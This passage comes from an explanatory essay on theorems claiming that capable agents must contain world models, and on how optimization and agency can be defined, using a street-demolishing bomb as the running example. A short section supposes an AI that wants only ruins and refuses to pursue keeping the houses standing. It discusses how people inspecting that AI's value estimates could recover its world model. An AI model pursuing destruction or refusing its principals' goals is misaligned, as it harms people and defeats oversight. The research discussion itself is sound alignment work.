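An older result shows why it isn't enough to prove that an agent has a model in some sense. As Richens, Everitt and Abel explain in *General agents need world models* (2025), another version of their paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's *good regulator theorem* of 1970 shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that minimizes its environment's entropy must choose its actions deterministically. The theorem is famous for the claim that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system, but Conant and Ashby count the controller's rule for choosing actions as a model even if it prescribes the same action in every state.

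The bomb fits this description well because it removes all 10 bits of uncertainty about the houses by doing the same thing every time. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a revised theorem in which every good regulator has a model, though possibly a trivial one. A useful theorem therefore has to establish how much the model contains, as the error limit of Richens and colleagues does.

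That still falls short of what Wentworth wants. Richens, Everitt and Abel acknowledge that their theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one for planning. Wentworth also rules out proofs that work only in worlds without hidden information or with too few states to represent everyday life. The number of test goals is a practical obstacle too. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know*, it is proportional to the length of the goals, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. With two actions and goals of length 100, that is around 200 million goals for ten houses and around 200 trillion for twenty.

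Several papers from 2026 relax the original assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* limits average failure instead of failure on every goal, and allows random choices. It also covers worlds with hidden information, where the agent's memory must distinguish situations with different futures. Its results apply only to distinctions that the tasks test. If no task depends on whether the corner house is standing, an agent can do perfectly well without tracking that.

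*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives in the wrecking-ball question always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but we learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that an agent that never chooses at random needs to handle only goals with two alternative sequences, a much smaller set than the original theorem assumes.

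In his extension to hidden information, the test goals have no deadline, so after the first choice an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has made enough attempts. It only has to work out which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes suspects that the result might fail if delays were penalized. The proof therefore relies much more on an ability to forecast than on an ability to steer, whereas Wentworth's premise was about steering.

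*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that isn't told which of several worlds it is in. Suppose a left-hand button works in one city and a right-hand button works in another, but the control panels look the same. An agent that does well in both cities must have different memories in each when it reaches the panel. Suppose also that it always reaches the panel, a wrong press loses one unit of value, and the agent falls short of the best result by at most 0.1 units in either city. Then, ignoring any discount for delay, its memories in the two cities must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if one button works in both cities, the theorem doesn't require the agent to remember anything. Jermyn's point about brute force applies here too.

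### An AI that wants only ruins

If an AI devoted to destruction refuses to pursue "all ten houses are standing tomorrow", its failure rate on that goal is 100 percent, like the bomb's. An outside observer therefore can't apply the theorem of Richens and colleagues to this AI either, however good its plans for destruction are.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, offer a partial solution for people who can look inside the AI. Many AI systems learn to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. If an action always leads to the same next state, accurate estimates satisfy

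value of action = reward in next state + γ × value of next state

where γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. You can calculate the right-hand side for every state and look for the one that matches the value of the action. If only one state matches, that is where the action leads. A single goal is therefore enough to recover the AI's model of a finite world without chance events, as long as no two states give the same number.

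A simple desire for ruins doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the AI can knock down one house a day and gets a reward only when all ten are down. The value of a pattern of standing and fallen houses then depends only on how many are standing, so the 1,024 patterns share just 11 values. You could learn that an action knocks down a house, but not which one. If the AI valued every pattern slightly differently, you could recover the result of every action.

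When actions have uncertain results, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states, or 1,024 for the street. Letcher and colleagues often needed far fewer in experiments. In a simulated four-room building, they recovered nearly perfect models from one goal when movement was predictable, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

The method could reveal a detailed model in an AI that has only one goal, which neither the equilibrium baseline nor the theorem about many goals can do. But it starts from the AI's internal estimates, so it can't be applied to a bomb, which has none, and it doesn't help an observer who sees only the AI's effects on the world.

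### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers disagree about whether something like the bomb should count as an optimizer. Altair's group accepts that it can. *Defining optimization* counts systems that settle into an attractor as optimizers, but describes them as boring and agents as more interesting. Dovetail calls a system optimizing if it moves up a given ordering of its states. The street with the bomb qualifies if the ordering ranks ruins highest, but not if it ranks standing houses highest.

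If explosions count as optimization, the definition doesn't have to be revised whenever someone finds another case like a bomb. But calling something an optimizer is then no longer much of a warning, and most of the difficulty lies in defining an agent. Dovetail considers agents especially dangerous because they are "trying" to change things, unlike a ball rolling into a valley.

*Agent structure problem* adds that if the conjecture proves false, some systems could perform reliably in many environments without being built like agents, and these would be less dangerous. The bomb example suggests that this is only partly true. Unlike an agent, a bomb won't look for another way to flatten the street after the police disarm it, but it does just as much damage if it goes off.

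Flint prefers to ask about the whole system rather than the bomb. He discusses Daniel Filan's puzzle about whether a person's liver is an optimizer for income, since the person couldn't earn money without it. Flint thinks this is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The person and the economy together may form an optimizing system, but that doesn't mean one part of it is the optimizer. So he doesn't expect the question "is X an optimizer?" to always have an answer. Filan replied that the liver is clearly an optimizer, because it reliably performs its functions in the body, but that it doesn't optimize for income.

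Flint also treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system, and adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes it a stronger one. A street with a bomb also becomes a more robust system if you add a person who would replace the bomb if it were disarmed. This view works well for describing what happened, but someone who wants to prevent the next explosion still has to decide which part of the system to stop.

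Others give priority to stating the baseline openly. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel make the default distribution an explicit input to their measures, so nobody can report a score without choosing one. One reader of Flint's essay argued that the description matters too, because whether a system seems to optimize depends mostly on whether its target looks like a natural category to the observer. What looks natural depends on what the observer has seen before. On this view, "the bomb scores 20 bits" is incomplete without the baseline and description, and people who disagree about the number may have used different ones.

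The deeper disagreement is over whether one set of inputs will turn out to be special. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* expresses the hope that one will. It follows the example of Claude Shannon, who derived his measure of information from a few intuitive requirements, which persuaded many people to adopt it. If a natural requirement of robust success implied one particular internal structure, that would be a strong reason to define agents by that structure. The theorems so far recover models of the world but don't show that the agent plans with them. Even a complete theorem would give no reason to use its measure for damage, because a good test for agency could score the bomb at zero even though it left ten families homeless.
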